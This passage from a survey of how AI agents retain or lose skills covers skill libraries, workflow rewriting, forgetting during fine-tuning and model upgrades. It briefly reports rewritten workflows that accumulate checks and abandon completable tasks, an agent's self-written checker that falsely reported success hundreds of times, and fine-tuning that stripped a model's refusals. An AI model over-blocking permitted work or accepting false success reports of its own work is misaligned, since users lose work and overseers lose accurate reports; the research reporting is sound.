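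Checking the saved result after acting worked in both cases, with success rates of 91% when the documentation was complete and 69% when it wasn't. It took 6.5 model calls per task with complete documentation and 10.6 without, compared with about three for an agent whose experience was valid. One model, Qwen3.8-Flash, checked every time unprompted, and the changes didn't lower its success rate when the documentation was complete. When the service returned the saved event or task after each change the agent made, success rose from 45% to 79%, with 4.6 model calls per task.

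A memory can include the habit of checking. When the researchers replaced the agents' first task with a written example that included a check, most agents copied the check along with the outdated call, and 88% of runs succeeded.

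## Do skill libraries and workflows survive revision?

Many agents keep notes and a library of skills, which are saved programs or written procedures. In recent experiments, some skills stayed useful across dozens of tasks and even in a different simulator, though agents never used most of what they saved. The largest measured losses came when an agent applied an intact skill to the wrong kind of task.

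### Voyager and what followed

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built one of the first such libraries for Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 proposes a task, writes a program to do it, runs the program in the game and revises it using any error messages. If a separate GPT-4 check confirms that the task is complete, Voyager saves the program with a description of what it does. After four unsuccessful rounds, it tries another task. For each new task, Voyager retrieves the five programs whose descriptions best match the task. The new program can call them, so complex skills can build on simple ones.

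The study includes an early version of a net-gain test. The researchers moved the agent to a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks. The skill library mostly saved time. With it, the agent completed each task in all three attempts, averaging 18 to 21 rounds of prompting depending on the task. Without it, the agent averaged 26 to 36 rounds and failed one attempt at making a diamond pickaxe.

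The Voyager paper also claims that saving skills as programs reduces catastrophic forgetting. The new-world test partly supports this, since the skills still worked in the new world. But the rules of the game never changed and the library could grow without limit, so no skill could become outdated or need to be removed to make room for another.

The word "skill" has since broadened. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) applies it to functions, written instructions, workflow graphs and adapters, as long as an agent can call them again. The workflows in *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024) are text that the agent reads as guidance. In other systems, a workflow is a program that fixes the order of the model's steps, the prompt for each step and the checks between them. Rewriting that kind of workflow can change how the agent handles every task.

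### Why code might outlast notes

Know-how built into technology lasted better at the car-parts suppliers, and a saved program is a little like a factory fixture. It works the same way each time without the agent having to interpret it, and the agent can test it before saving it.

*Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (2025) found that agents had an 11.3% higher success rate on web tasks with skills saved as programs than with text workflows. But testing seems to matter more than format. When agents could only read their skills, not run them, they succeeded on 32.6% of tasks with untested text, 36.4% with tested programs and 39.0% with tested text. Code's clearest advantage may be its lower cost. In *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026), code skills were the most cost-effective kind across different tasks and models, although the study didn't include flagship models and results varied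 widely between runs for every method.

A program can lose its value without anyone editing it. The service it calls may change, as in the tests of silent tool changes. A full library may delete the program, or a search may return a different one. *SkillOps* (2026) calls the build-up of such defects "skill technical debt" and criticizes current systems for being designed as if a library stays healthy as it grows. *SkillLens* (2026) cites benchmarks in which agents had trouble using skills from large, noisy collections.

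### Do agents reuse what they save?

A skill that an agent never reuses makes the library bigger but adds nothing to the net gain. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, looked for reuse in two systems that solve mathematics problems. One of them, LEGO-Prover, turns ordinary proofs into formal ones that a computer can check. It had saved more than 20,000 lemmas, smaller results that might help with other proofs. According to its records, the model was shown 1,233 of these lemmas while writing its successful proofs. Only one lemma appeared word for word in two proofs.

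The other system, TroVE, saves Python functions. It reused a saved function in three correct answers out of 3,201 questions, and those functions only tested whether a number was prime or a perfect square. When the researchers stopped TroVE from using its library but let it make the same number of attempts, accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested. They attributed TroVE's success mainly to generating many answers and choosing the most common one.

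*LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), a follow-up with newer models, again found no direct reuse. With GPT-4o and 50 attempts per problem, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% of a sample of problems, against 23.1% for a simpler method without a library. But each LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computation. With equal computation, LEGO-Prover solved 23.8%, so nearly all of the apparent gain came from the extra computation.

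These models are old now, and varied mathematics questions may offer few chances for reuse. Robot tasks have more in common, since most involve gripping something. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had recent models write programs for simulated robot arms, with and without a skill library and with the same time for each task. On the first half of RoboLab, the hardest group of tasks, Claude Opus 5 reused 202 different skills a total of 660 times. It used one skill, for gripping a bowl by its rim, in 66 later programs. About half of its RoboLab programs used skills it had written in another simulator with different physics and robot commands. These skills were general routines for moving and gripping rather than solutions to particular tasks.

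Even so, final programs used only 16% to 21% of the skills saved in a run, and newer versions had superseded 96 to 133 skills per run. The most-used tenth of skills accounted for 40% to 68% of all uses. The number of surviving skills is therefore a poor measure of retention. An agent might lose four-fifths of its library with no effect on its work, but losing one heavily used gripping routine could make it fail at dozens of tasks.

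The net gain from a library depended on how well the model did without one. A library added an average of 12.0 points when the model alone succeeded on 30% to 80% of tasks, 3.0 points when it succeeded on fewer, and 0.9 points when it succeeded on more. Strong models had little room to improve, and weak ones rarely reused what they had saved. Kimi K3, a model in the middle range, gained more as it gathered experience. Its library lowered its RoboLab scores by 26 points over the first seven steps of the sequence but raised them by 24 to 35 points from step 28 on.

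GPT-5.6 Sol did worse with its own library, scoring 42.4% on RoboLab instead of 46.9%, but did much better with one that Opus wrote. It tended to reuse distances and thresholds from earlier tasks and keep adjusting them after they failed in a new scene.

Saving a mistake as code can also make it last. In one run without an outside grader, Opus used sixteen attempts to write a program that checked whether it had put an object in the right place. The checker reported success on 699 later attempts and was wrong about 91% of them. Opus had recorded the checker's result as a fact, so the error carried over into every later session. That run scored 4.6%, while two runs with the same setup but without the faulty checker scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

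### What happens to old abilities when an agent revises itself?

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, study interference under the name "capability erosion". It occurs when an update raises the agent's average loss, a measure of error, on the kinds of task it met earlier:

L_old(after the update) > L_old(before the update)

The update can be to a workflow, a skill library, the model's weights or a written memory. To explain why erosion happens, Yu and colleagues suppose that the agent starts out as good as it can be at the old tasks, at least compared with slightly different versions of itself. A small update for a new task then raises the old loss by approximately:

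½ · η² · gᵀHg

Here η is the size of the update, g is the direction that improves the new task, and H describes how sharply the old loss curves in each direction. The agent starts at a minimum of the old loss. Moving it in a flat direction barely raises that loss, but moving it in a steep direction raises it more, and the increase grows with the square of the distance. If the curvature stays the same, ten equal steps in one direction do a hundred times as much damage as one step, while ten steps in random directions do about ten times as much on average. By this argument, a lasting shift to one new kind of work should be more harmful than varied work.

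If the agent is not yet at its best on the old tasks, an update for new ones can improve both, which may be why some of the gains that Chen and colleagues measured grew after the agent had moved on to new tasks. Only weights change smoothly enough for the formula to apply directly. Deleting a skill is an abrupt change, so the argument applies to libraries and workflows only by analogy.

Yu and colleagues tested workflows on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telephone company. They started with a workflow built for simple tasks and had GPT-5.1 rewrite it up to three times, using records of failures on complex tasks. In a parallel version, they added a preservation rule that reminded GPT-5.1 of the original workflow's main objectives, output requirements and ways of avoiding failure.

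Ordinary rewriting kept adding validation steps to the workflow. One extra check can stop a bad intermediate result from ruining a long task, but as the checks accumulated, the workflow began to reject valid actions that looked slightly unusual, and it ended tasks it could still have completed.

Afterward, the ordinary workflow succeeded on 41.8% of simple tasks and the one with the preservation rule on 52.8%. This 11-point difference measures the benefit of the rule rather than the size of the loss, because the table of results doesn't include the workflow from which both versions started. The percentages are averages over three businesses with only 68 simple tasks in total. The workflow with the rule succeeded on 35 of those tasks and the ordinary one on 27, a difference that could be due to chance.

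The rule helped more clearly on the complex tasks, where its workflow solved 48 of 145 and the ordinary one solved 30. The rule seems to have produced a better workflow in general, which is useful, but the gain is weak evidence about forgetting because these were the tasks that the rewriting was meant to improve.

The skill experiment has a similar problem, because the preservation rule helped most in the subject the agent learned last, whose skills no later subject could have displaced. The agent learned algebra, then geometry, then number theory, with room for only 30 skills. When the library was full, the ordinary version deleted the least-used skills, while the preservation rule merged similar skills and protected those that had often been useful. Across two models, the rule raised final scores by 1.6 and 1.8 points in algebra, 0.4 and 0.3 points in geometry, and 2.4 and 2.6 points in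 number theory.

A full library does put a ceiling on knowledge, as in the knowledge-stock equation. The agent could add up to three skills in each update cycle. If it deletes three of its 30 skills at random to make room, each has a 90% chance of surviving. With λ at 0.9 per cycle and q at three skills, the ceiling is 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30, the size of the library. But deletion by lack of use isn't random, so an agent that stops doing geometry will lose its geometry skills first, even if it needs them again next month.

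Yu and colleagues give a numerical starting score only for written memory. Agents averaged 83.9% on three earlier areas of mathematics before they added notes on geometry and 81.6% afterward, or 83.3% with a rule that protected reliable notes. Calculating the share of the original gain that the agents kept would also require their scores with no memory. If their original notes had added 4 points, the 2.3-point loss would be more than half of the gain, but if the notes had added 20 points, it would be about a tenth. In the experiment on weights, two small models trained on one medical subject after another, and a preservation rule improved their final scores by 0.1 to 1.4 points.

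### The right skill for the wrong task

*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* includes starting scores. Its coding agent repairs nine kinds of bug. After each batch of repairs, a model proposes a new skill, a written instruction of up to 360 characters. A set of tests determines whether the skill is accepted.

In the first eight runs, the agent used one skill for every task, and the strictest tests accepted only one update per run, a rule about boundary conditions. The rule raised scores on boundary bugs by 39.8 points but lowered them by 46.1 points on bugs involving missing values and by 23.4 on rotation bugs, with smaller losses elsewhere. Boundary bugs are one of nine equally weighted kinds, so the gross gain in the overall score was 4.4 points. After the losses, the overall score fell from 77.5 to 70.7, a net loss of 6.8 points and a retained share of about −150%.

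Supplying the same rule only for boundary bugs raised the overall score to 81.9. The skill's text was unchanged, so the damage came entirely from applying it to other kinds of bugs. The strict tests couldn't have caught this, because the agent hadn't yet met any other kind of bug when the rule passed them.

Further experiments, with 27 runs of twelve updates each, compared shared and separate skills under different standards for accepting an update. These are the final scores out of 100:

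| Standard for accepting an update | One shared skill | Separate skill for each kind of bug |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Any usable proposal | 67.8 | 94.0 |
| Better average on visible tests, with no average loss on earlier ones | 74.6 | 95.3 |
| Strict tests, including hidden ones | 74.3 | 86.2 |

The agent's results depended more on how widely it applied each skill than on how carefully it chose what to save. With one shared skill, it ended up slightly or considerably worse than if it had never updated, whatever standard it used to choose what to save. With separate skills, it gained 17.6 points even when it accepted any usable proposal. Strict tests prevented immediate losses but also rejected many useful skills.

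This is better evidence that separate skills can accumulate than that they survive repeated revision. Only three of the nine kinds of bug came up twice, so the agent could replace any separate skill at most once, and under the strict tests it never did. The damage to rewritten notes, by contrast, built up over many rounds.

In the benchmark, the agent also received a label for the kind of bug it was facing, which it wouldn't have in most jobs. When the researchers deliberately gave it the wrong skill, its score fell to 68.6, below the 76.4 it achieved with no updates. On these averages, an agent that always used some learned skill would have to choose the right kind at least 44% of the time to do better than with no updates. When a simple classifier chose the skills, and used the original instruction if it was unsure, the agent scored 80.5, keeping about two-fifths of the gain it had made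 with the correct labels.

The results also depended on the model. The agent in these runs used Qwen3-Coder-Next. With GPT-OSS-120B, the average was 90.9 without updates and 91.4 with separate skills, a difference that could be due to chance. Only two updates passed the strict tests in all 27 runs.

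## Does new fine-tuning erase what earlier training taught?

Fine-tuning a model on a new task often makes it worse at old ones. How much worse depends heavily on the training method. In most comparisons, models that learn from their own attempts lose much less than models that learn from someone else's answers. A short round of retraining can also bring back some of the knowledge a model seemed to have lost.

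### Why learning one task can damage another

A neural network uses the same weights for everything, unlike a file of notes, which has a separate line for each fact. For example, a toy network might multiply each of two inputs by a weight and add the results. Its old task is to output 2 for the input (1, 1), which it does when both weights are 1. Its new task is to output 3 for the input (1, 0). Only the first weight affects that answer, so training on the new task raises that weight from 1 to 3. The network now outputs 4 on the old task instead of 2.

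Weights of 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks, but nothing in the new data caused training to change the second weight. The squared error on the old task is 1 when the first weight has moved by 1, and 4 when it has moved by 2. Yu and colleagues' formula for capability erosion has the same quadratic growth.

In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen described "catastrophic interference" in small networks that learned one set of material after another. By 2017, researchers had developed two kinds of remedy that are still in use. Kirkpatrick and colleagues penalized changes to weights that mattered for old tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato stored some old examples and blocked updates that would raise the error on them.

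### How developers limit the damage

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. If the toy network trained on both of its examples, it would find weights of 3 and −1. But replay requires the developer to keep the old data, which privacy rules or storage costs may prevent.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues' method, elastic weight consolidation, doesn't need the old data once it has measured how important each weight is. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

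penalty = (c/2) · Σ F_k · (θ_k − θ_k,old)²

Here θ_k is the current value of weight k, θ_k,old is its value after the old task, and c sets the strength of the penalty. F_k is the weight's importance, measured by how sensitive the model's old answers are to it. A weight that hardly affects those answers can change freely. But the formula treats each weight separately, so it can miss solutions in which changes to two weights cancel out. In the toy network, both weights are equally important. If the penalty counts as much as the new error, the first weight stops at 2, the second stays at 1, and the network's answers to both tasks are off by 1.

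Measuring how important each weight is takes a lot of computation in large models. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead identify the weights that changed most during each task and discourage changes to them during later tasks. After a model had learned five tasks in turn, its average score was 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for the best method without this protection. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave 56.2%, so the choice of weights mattered.

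Adapters limit the damage by keeping the base model frozen. LoRA, the most common kind, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a typical adapter might train about 65,000 weights instead of 16.8 million. Detaching the adapter restores the original model exactly. While attached, it can still make the model worse at old tasks, and if it learns several tasks in turn, later ones can overwrite earlier ones. Using a separate adapter for each task prevents the overwriting, but then the agent has to choose the right one, as it did with separate skills for different kinds of bugs.

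### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers that people or another model wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. GRPO, a common version of reinforcement learning, makes each answer more or less likely according to how far its score is above or below the average of those answers' scores.

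Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained the 3-billion-parameter language model Qwen 2.5 on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. For each method they trained dozens of models with different settings, then tested them on the new skill and on unrelated older ones. Reinforcement learning left the older skills almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only by damaging the older skills, most severely when the new task was mathematics.

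Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern in larger models. The table shows the gain on the new task and the average drop on other tasks, both in percentage points; a negative drop is an improvement.

| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
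| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The two studies explain the difference in overlapping ways. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's answers on the new task. They measure this distance with the KL divergence:

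KL = Σ p_old(y) · log(p_old(y) / p_new(y))

The sum covers every possible answer y, and p_old and p_new are the probabilities of that answer before and after training. A curve based on this distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in the language models. Reinforcement learning tends to keep the distance small because it can only reinforce answers the model already gives. The small network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning when it was trained on supervised labels that solved the new task with the least possible change.

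Chen and colleagues found that this relationship did not always hold in their experiments, which they attribute to training on the model's own current answers. A model fine-tuned on correct answers it had written before training began still forgot a lot, but it forgot little or nothing when it wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. Collecting new answers once per pass is also more practical than doing so at every step because it takes less compute.

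Both studies trained each model on a single new task. Luo and colleagues trained a model that handles images and text, Qwen3-VL-4B, on five tasks in turn: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. Dividing the average gain left at the end by the average gain just after each task gives an approximate retained share:

| Training method | Before training | Just after each task | After all five tasks | Share of gain kept |
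|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 34.7% | 62.8% | 40.3% | 20% |
| GRPO | 34.5% | 59.3% | 48.5% | 56% |
| GSPO (another form of reinforcement learning) | 34.5% | 70.1% | 55.9% | 60% |
| Luo and colleagues' method | 34.5% | 69.7% | 67.3% | 93% |

These averages understate the forgetting because they include the fifth task, which no later training could damage. Over the first four tasks, the average loss was about 14 points with GRPO and 28 with supervised fine-tuning. With GRPO, the final navigation score was 15.3%, below the 20.8% the model had scored before any training. The average score on eleven other tests, which measured older abilities, also fell, from 59.5% to 53.1% with GRPO and to 44.9% with supervised fine-tuning.

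Luo and colleagues suggest that earlier studies underestimated forgetting, partly because their models may already have seen the older test material during pretraining. Another likely reason is that training on one new task gives less opportunity for damage than training on five. Reinforcement learning still led to less forgetting, and *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports that it caused negligible loss of instruction-following in another family of models. The evidence supports the claim that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but not that it prevents forgetting.

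### Models that teach themselves

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, which many jobs lack. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses expert demonstrations instead. The model first answers a question unaided. A second copy, which can see an expert's demonstration, then estimates how likely each word of that answer should be, and training moves the unaided model toward those estimates. On tool-use questions, a model that solved 42% unaided solved all of them when it could see the demonstrations, so its estimates could guide the unaided model. A model trained this way on three skills in sequence learned each one and kept the others. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, performance on each skill fell as soon as training on the next one began.

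A related method, SDPO, gives the teaching copy feedback on the model's attempts. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that SDPO balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO after training on a coding task. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found the reverse when a model learned mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. SDPO raised its mathematics score from 32.7% to 56.4%, but the score fell to 34.4% by the end, leaving 7% of the gain. GRPO raised the mathematics score only to 44.7% at first, but the GRPO-trained model finished above its starting level in every category.

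Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to how much guidance SDPO gives. SDPO adjusts the model at every word, and each adjustment also reinforces the teacher's mistakes and habits. In a version that updated the teacher quickly, these errors fed back into the teacher, and the model's scores fell to nearly zero after the third subject. Training a model on its own answers therefore doesn't guarantee that it will keep what it knew.

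### Forgetting within a single training run

A model can also lose abilities while it trains on one unchanging set of problems. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, and the last checkpoint often fails problems that an earlier one solved. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) call this temporal forgetting in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*. They saved eight checkpoints per run and counted the questions that at least one checkpoint answered correctly but the last got wrong. These made up between 6.4% and 56.1% of all questions, depending on the model, training method and test. The abstract describes these figures as percentages of the final errors, but that contradicts the paper's definition and results.

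The top figure is weak evidence of forgetting. It comes from GPQA, a test with four choices per question. The final model scored 25.3%, about what guessing would give. Eight checkpoints answering independently at random would produce a temporal forgetting score of 65%. On MATH-500, a competition mathematics test where a lucky guess is much less likely, the forgetting scores ranged from 6.4% to 29.8%.

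Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-OPD*, looked for the same effect in agents. They trained a small model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia and saved 100 checkpoints. The last checkpoint solved 2,808 tasks, but 4,553 tasks, 62% more, were each solved by at least three checkpoints. Requiring three successes removes some flukes, but not all. If a model always had a 5% chance of solving a task, and its results at different checkpoints were independent, it would still solve the task at three or more checkpoints 88% of the time without ever learning or forgetting anything. The gap therefore includes tasks the agent could never do reliably.

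To recover lost abilities, Bian and colleagues train the best checkpoint as a student and use the others as teachers. They periodically choose the teacher that best solves the problems the student currently fails, giving extra weight to problems that earlier teachers missed. On problems where that teacher succeeds more often than the student, they train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for each word of the student's failed attempts. This form of distillation (training one model to imitate another's outputs) raised average accuracy on seven question-answering tests by 2.8, 7.4 and 2.6 points for three models.

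The recovery was small in one of these models. Out of 2,000 questions, the student regained 60 but lost 45 that it had previously answered correctly, so its accuracy rose from 55.25% to 56.0%. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in six, and the researchers had picked the student's best version using the same questions. Distillation also didn't combine everything the checkpoints could do, since one early checkpoint answered 78 questions that the student got wrong. The gains on the separate tests are better evidence that distillation helps.

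Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, measured the losses using several attempts at each question. They added up how far each question's success rate rose from its starting level to its peak, then subtracted how far it had fallen from that peak by the end. For Qwen3-8B on mathematics, the gain was 28.2 points and the loss 17.5, leaving a net gain of 10.7. Luck in the peak scores inflates the gain and the loss equally, so it doesn't affect the net figure.

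Part of the problem is that GRPO learns only from differences in score within a group of answers. If the model forgets a problem so thoroughly that every attempt fails, all the answers score the same and training has nothing to reinforce. Shen and colleagues therefore stored correct solutions and replayed a few at each step, favoring problems with low recent success rates. With replay, Qwen3-8B gained less, at 22.1 points, but lost only 4.5, so its net gain rose to 17.6. On puzzles in which letters stand for digits, a smaller model stalled at 31.8% with ordinary training but reached 58.6% with replay.

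### Is the knowledge gone, or only hidden?

A wrong answer doesn't show whether a model has lost a fact or stopped using it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They taught a model facts about 100,000 fictional people, such as their birthdays and employers, and trained it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new fictional people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

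The researchers then retrained copies of the model on half of the original questions for one pass and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% in copies from those first 150 steps, and to 96% in copies from the end of training on the new people. Knowing one person's birthday doesn't reveal another's, so the answers must still have been in the weights. The drop in accuracy came mostly from the model losing the ability to produce them when asked.

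A similar test on a real model gave a less conclusive result. Llama 2's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 100% to zero after it trained on ten examples designed to make it obedient, and training on ten examples of refusals restored the rate to about 99%. The old behavior may have survived the first training, but refusing is simple enough that a few examples might have taught it again from scratch. For a skill, a fairer test would give the same retraining to a model that never had the skill. If the model that lost the skill recovers much faster, it had retained some of what it learned.

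Hidden knowledge can even return without old examples. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two sets of biographies and then on new people whose answers overlapped with those of only one set. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered as the model kept learning about the new people, and then slowly declined.

Palit and colleagues propose that training first shifts the model's internal representations of all facts in the same direction, toward the new answers. This hides the old facts but leaves the differences between them mostly intact. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shared shift interferes, and further training reverses it. Meanwhile, small changes to the representations of individual facts build up and cause lasting forgetting. When the researchers subtracted the shared shift, the collapse disappeared.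 When the new answers overlapped with those of both old sets, forgetting was slow and steady, without a sudden collapse.

Preventing the initial disruption can therefore save a lot of retraining. Zheng and colleagues kept the model's lower layers fixed while it learned about the new people, which raised its final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%. The other methods they tested that used no stored data reached at most 22%.

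Whether to call such a loss depreciation depends on what it takes to reverse it. At the end of Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the model answered only 11% of the old questions correctly, but after retraining it answered 96%, so at most about 4% of the knowledge was gone. Only that 4% fits the knowledge-stock equation, in which lost experience returns only through new production. The rest is closer to a machine that needs adjusting, although users get wrong answers until the model is retrained. A developer should therefore report the score before and after a fixed amount of retraining, along with the cost of that retraining.

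A developer who has kept an old checkpoint can also reload it with all its abilities intact, which a shipyard can't do with its former workforce, but the reloaded model lacks anything learned since. A model's weights change only when someone trains it, so a monthly λ for a fine-tuned model mainly reflects how often the developer updates it and by what method. The same model could have a λ of 1 in a month without updates and lose most of a skill in an afternoon of training.

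## What survives when the underlying model is replaced?

A new base model affects everything an agent has stored, and base models are replaced often. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Heirloom*, count at least three changes to Apple's on-device language model between mid-2025 and June 2026. Memories and adapters are supposed to last longer than the time between changes. If the base model changes every four months, knowledge meant to last three years has to survive nine replacements. If each replacement destroyed 10% of the remaining knowledge, about 39% would be left after three years.

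In the experiments so far, most written records were still useful to a different model. Adapters were much less useful, although developers could recover nearly all of their value by training the new model to imitate the old one. Skills learned by one model often helped a stronger model, except on tasks the stronger model could already do.

### How to tell a lost gain from an unnecessary one

The starting point is four scores: those of the old and new models, each with and without the accumulated state. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, report all four. They fine-tuned Llama 3.0 8B, a small open model, on instructions in Malagasy, Sinhala or Turkish. Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones left only the changes that training had made. They added those changes to Llama 3.1, the next version, without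 training it any further:

new fine-tuned weights ≈ new weights + (old fine-tuned weights − old weights)

These are the scores on a four-choice knowledge test in each language, where guessing would give about 25%:

| Language | Old model alone | Old model, fine-tuned | New model alone | New model with the old changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 30.8% | 43.2% | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Malagasy | 23.1% | 30.8% | 27.6% | 32.3% |
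| Sinhala | 23.3% | 29.0% | 33.0% | 32.3% |

In Turkish, the gain carried over in full, at 12.4 points on the old model and 15.5 on the new one. In Malagasy, it shrank from 7.7 points to 4.7. In Sinhala, the changes from fine-tuning the old model did not help the new one, but the new model without them still beat the fine-tuned old model by 4 points.

When the old state doesn't help the new model, the gain may be lost or the new model may no longer need it. A fifth score can distinguish the two. The developer rebuilds the state for the new model from the same experience, for example by repeating the fine-tuning, and checks whether that helps:

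| Outcome | Old state on the new model | Rebuilt state on the new model |
|---|---|---|
| The gain carries over | Helps | Helps |
| The gain is lost | Doesn't help, or harms | Helps |
| The new model no longer needs it | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |

Rebuilding can be expensive. A cheaper test is whether the new model alone does as well as the old model did with its state, as in Sinhala. If it does, users lose nothing by upgrading, but they might still miss an improvement that rebuilding would bring. This happened in Lin and colleagues' other experiment, which treated five checkpoints from the original training of one model, OLMo 2 7B, as successive versions. Fine-tuning on mathematics raised the earliest version's score on school problems from 13.2% to 45.1%. The last version passed the cheaper test, scoring 65.5% with no fine-tuning. But fine-tuning it directly added another 10 points,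 raising its score to 75.5%, while adding the earliest version's weight changes cut it to 19.6%.

### When a new model reads an old model's notes

Text has no such problem of fit, since any model can read it. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested whether a model can use what another model wrote. They scripted 48 histories of events, each with 160 questions about facts, changes, contradictions and links between events. The answers were random codes, so no model could know them from its training. They stored each history in four formats:

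- the full transcript
- chunks of the transcript, from which a search picks eight for each question
- free-form notes that a model writes under a size limit
- records with fixed fields, such as a project, the word "deadline" and a date, which a model fills in

Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each wrote notes and records, and each then answered questions from its own memory and from the other's. Goyal and Ray measure what survives the swap with this formula:

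retained performance = (new model's score with the old model's memory − chance) / (new model's score with its own memory − chance)

Chance is close to zero here. The last column below applies the formula to the average scores:

| Format | Model answering | With its own memory | With the other model's memory | Difference in points | Retained performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% | +9.91 | 126% |
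| Free-form notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% | −13.28 | 72% |
| Fixed fields | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% | −0.11 | 100% |
| Fixed fields | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% | +0.02 | 100% |

The two large differences for notes nearly cancel, so averaging over both directions would make swapping models look harmless. The differences come mostly from the quality of the notes. With Qwen's notes, the two models scored about the same, 47.2% for Qwen and 47.5% for Llama. Both did worse with Llama's notes. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, while Llama's kept only 64.5% despite taking up more space.

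The −13.28 is therefore easy to misread as the drop from switching models. An agent that switched from Llama to Qwen and kept its notes would go from 37.6% to 33.9%, a drop of 3.7 points. Since either model would score about zero without memory, these scores also measure the gain from the notes, and the agent would keep 90% of it. The formula gives 72% because it compares the old notes with the better ones Qwen could have written. The 90% therefore reflects the loss users would notice, while the 72% reflects what the developer could gain by rebuilding the notes. Neither figure accounts for notes becoming obsolete as models improve, since no model can guess a random code.

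To find where accuracy was lost, Goyal and Ray gave the models first the right note, then the original event. About 80% of the notes' shortfall from a perfect score arose when the first model wrote them. Accuracy did not improve when Qwen rewrote Llama's notes in its own style, which is consistent with the problem being missing facts rather than unfamiliar wording.

Repair followed the same pattern. The target was 90% of the score that the new model would get with notes it wrote itself. Working only from the old notes, neither model reached the target for any of the 48 histories. With the original history, Qwen reached it for 34 of the 48, at a median cost of about $0.76 each. Llama reached it for none, because every attempt hit the limit on output length before the notes were finished. A larger limit might have helped. Keeping the original history makes repair possible, but only for a model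 that can work through it. The history is also the most sensitive thing to keep, since in real use it contains everything users told the agent.

Transcripts stay intact through a model change, but an agent can lose the ability to find things in them. Many systems search with an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Goyal and Ray upgraded the embedding model to its next version. Accuracy was 42.6% with the old index, 47.5% after the new version had reprocessed half the passages, and 54.5% after it had reprocessed all of them. Both versions produce lists of 1,024 numbers, so mixing them in one index raised no error. Reprocessing every passage cost about a cent per history.

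The fixed fields did so well partly because Goyal and Ray designed them from the same event types that generated the histories. An agent working in a real office learns things nobody has made a field for. The choice of models is a bigger limitation. Both are small, similar in size and from different families, so the swap is more like changing suppliers than upgrading. A much stronger new model might get more out of poor notes. It might also have written such good notes on its own that its retained performance looks low even though users are better off.

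### When the adapter no longer fits

An adapter is trained on top of one set of frozen weights. Between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B, the number of layers fell from 36 to 32, three-quarters of the attention layers changed to a different type, and the vocabulary grew from about 152,000 tokens to 248,000. Much of an adapter trained on Qwen3-4B therefore has no matching weights in Qwen3.5-4B.

Chen and colleagues measured what a phone user would lose. Their main task is to predict which of 15 tags a person would give a film, using the histories of 19 people who had each tagged between 92 and 251 films. The phone's maker supplies a general adapter trained on other people's tags, and the phone trains it further on its owner's. These are the average accuracies for three upgrades:

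| Model | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, personal adapter | 54.3% | 58.9% | 57.0% |
| New model, general adapter | 38.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
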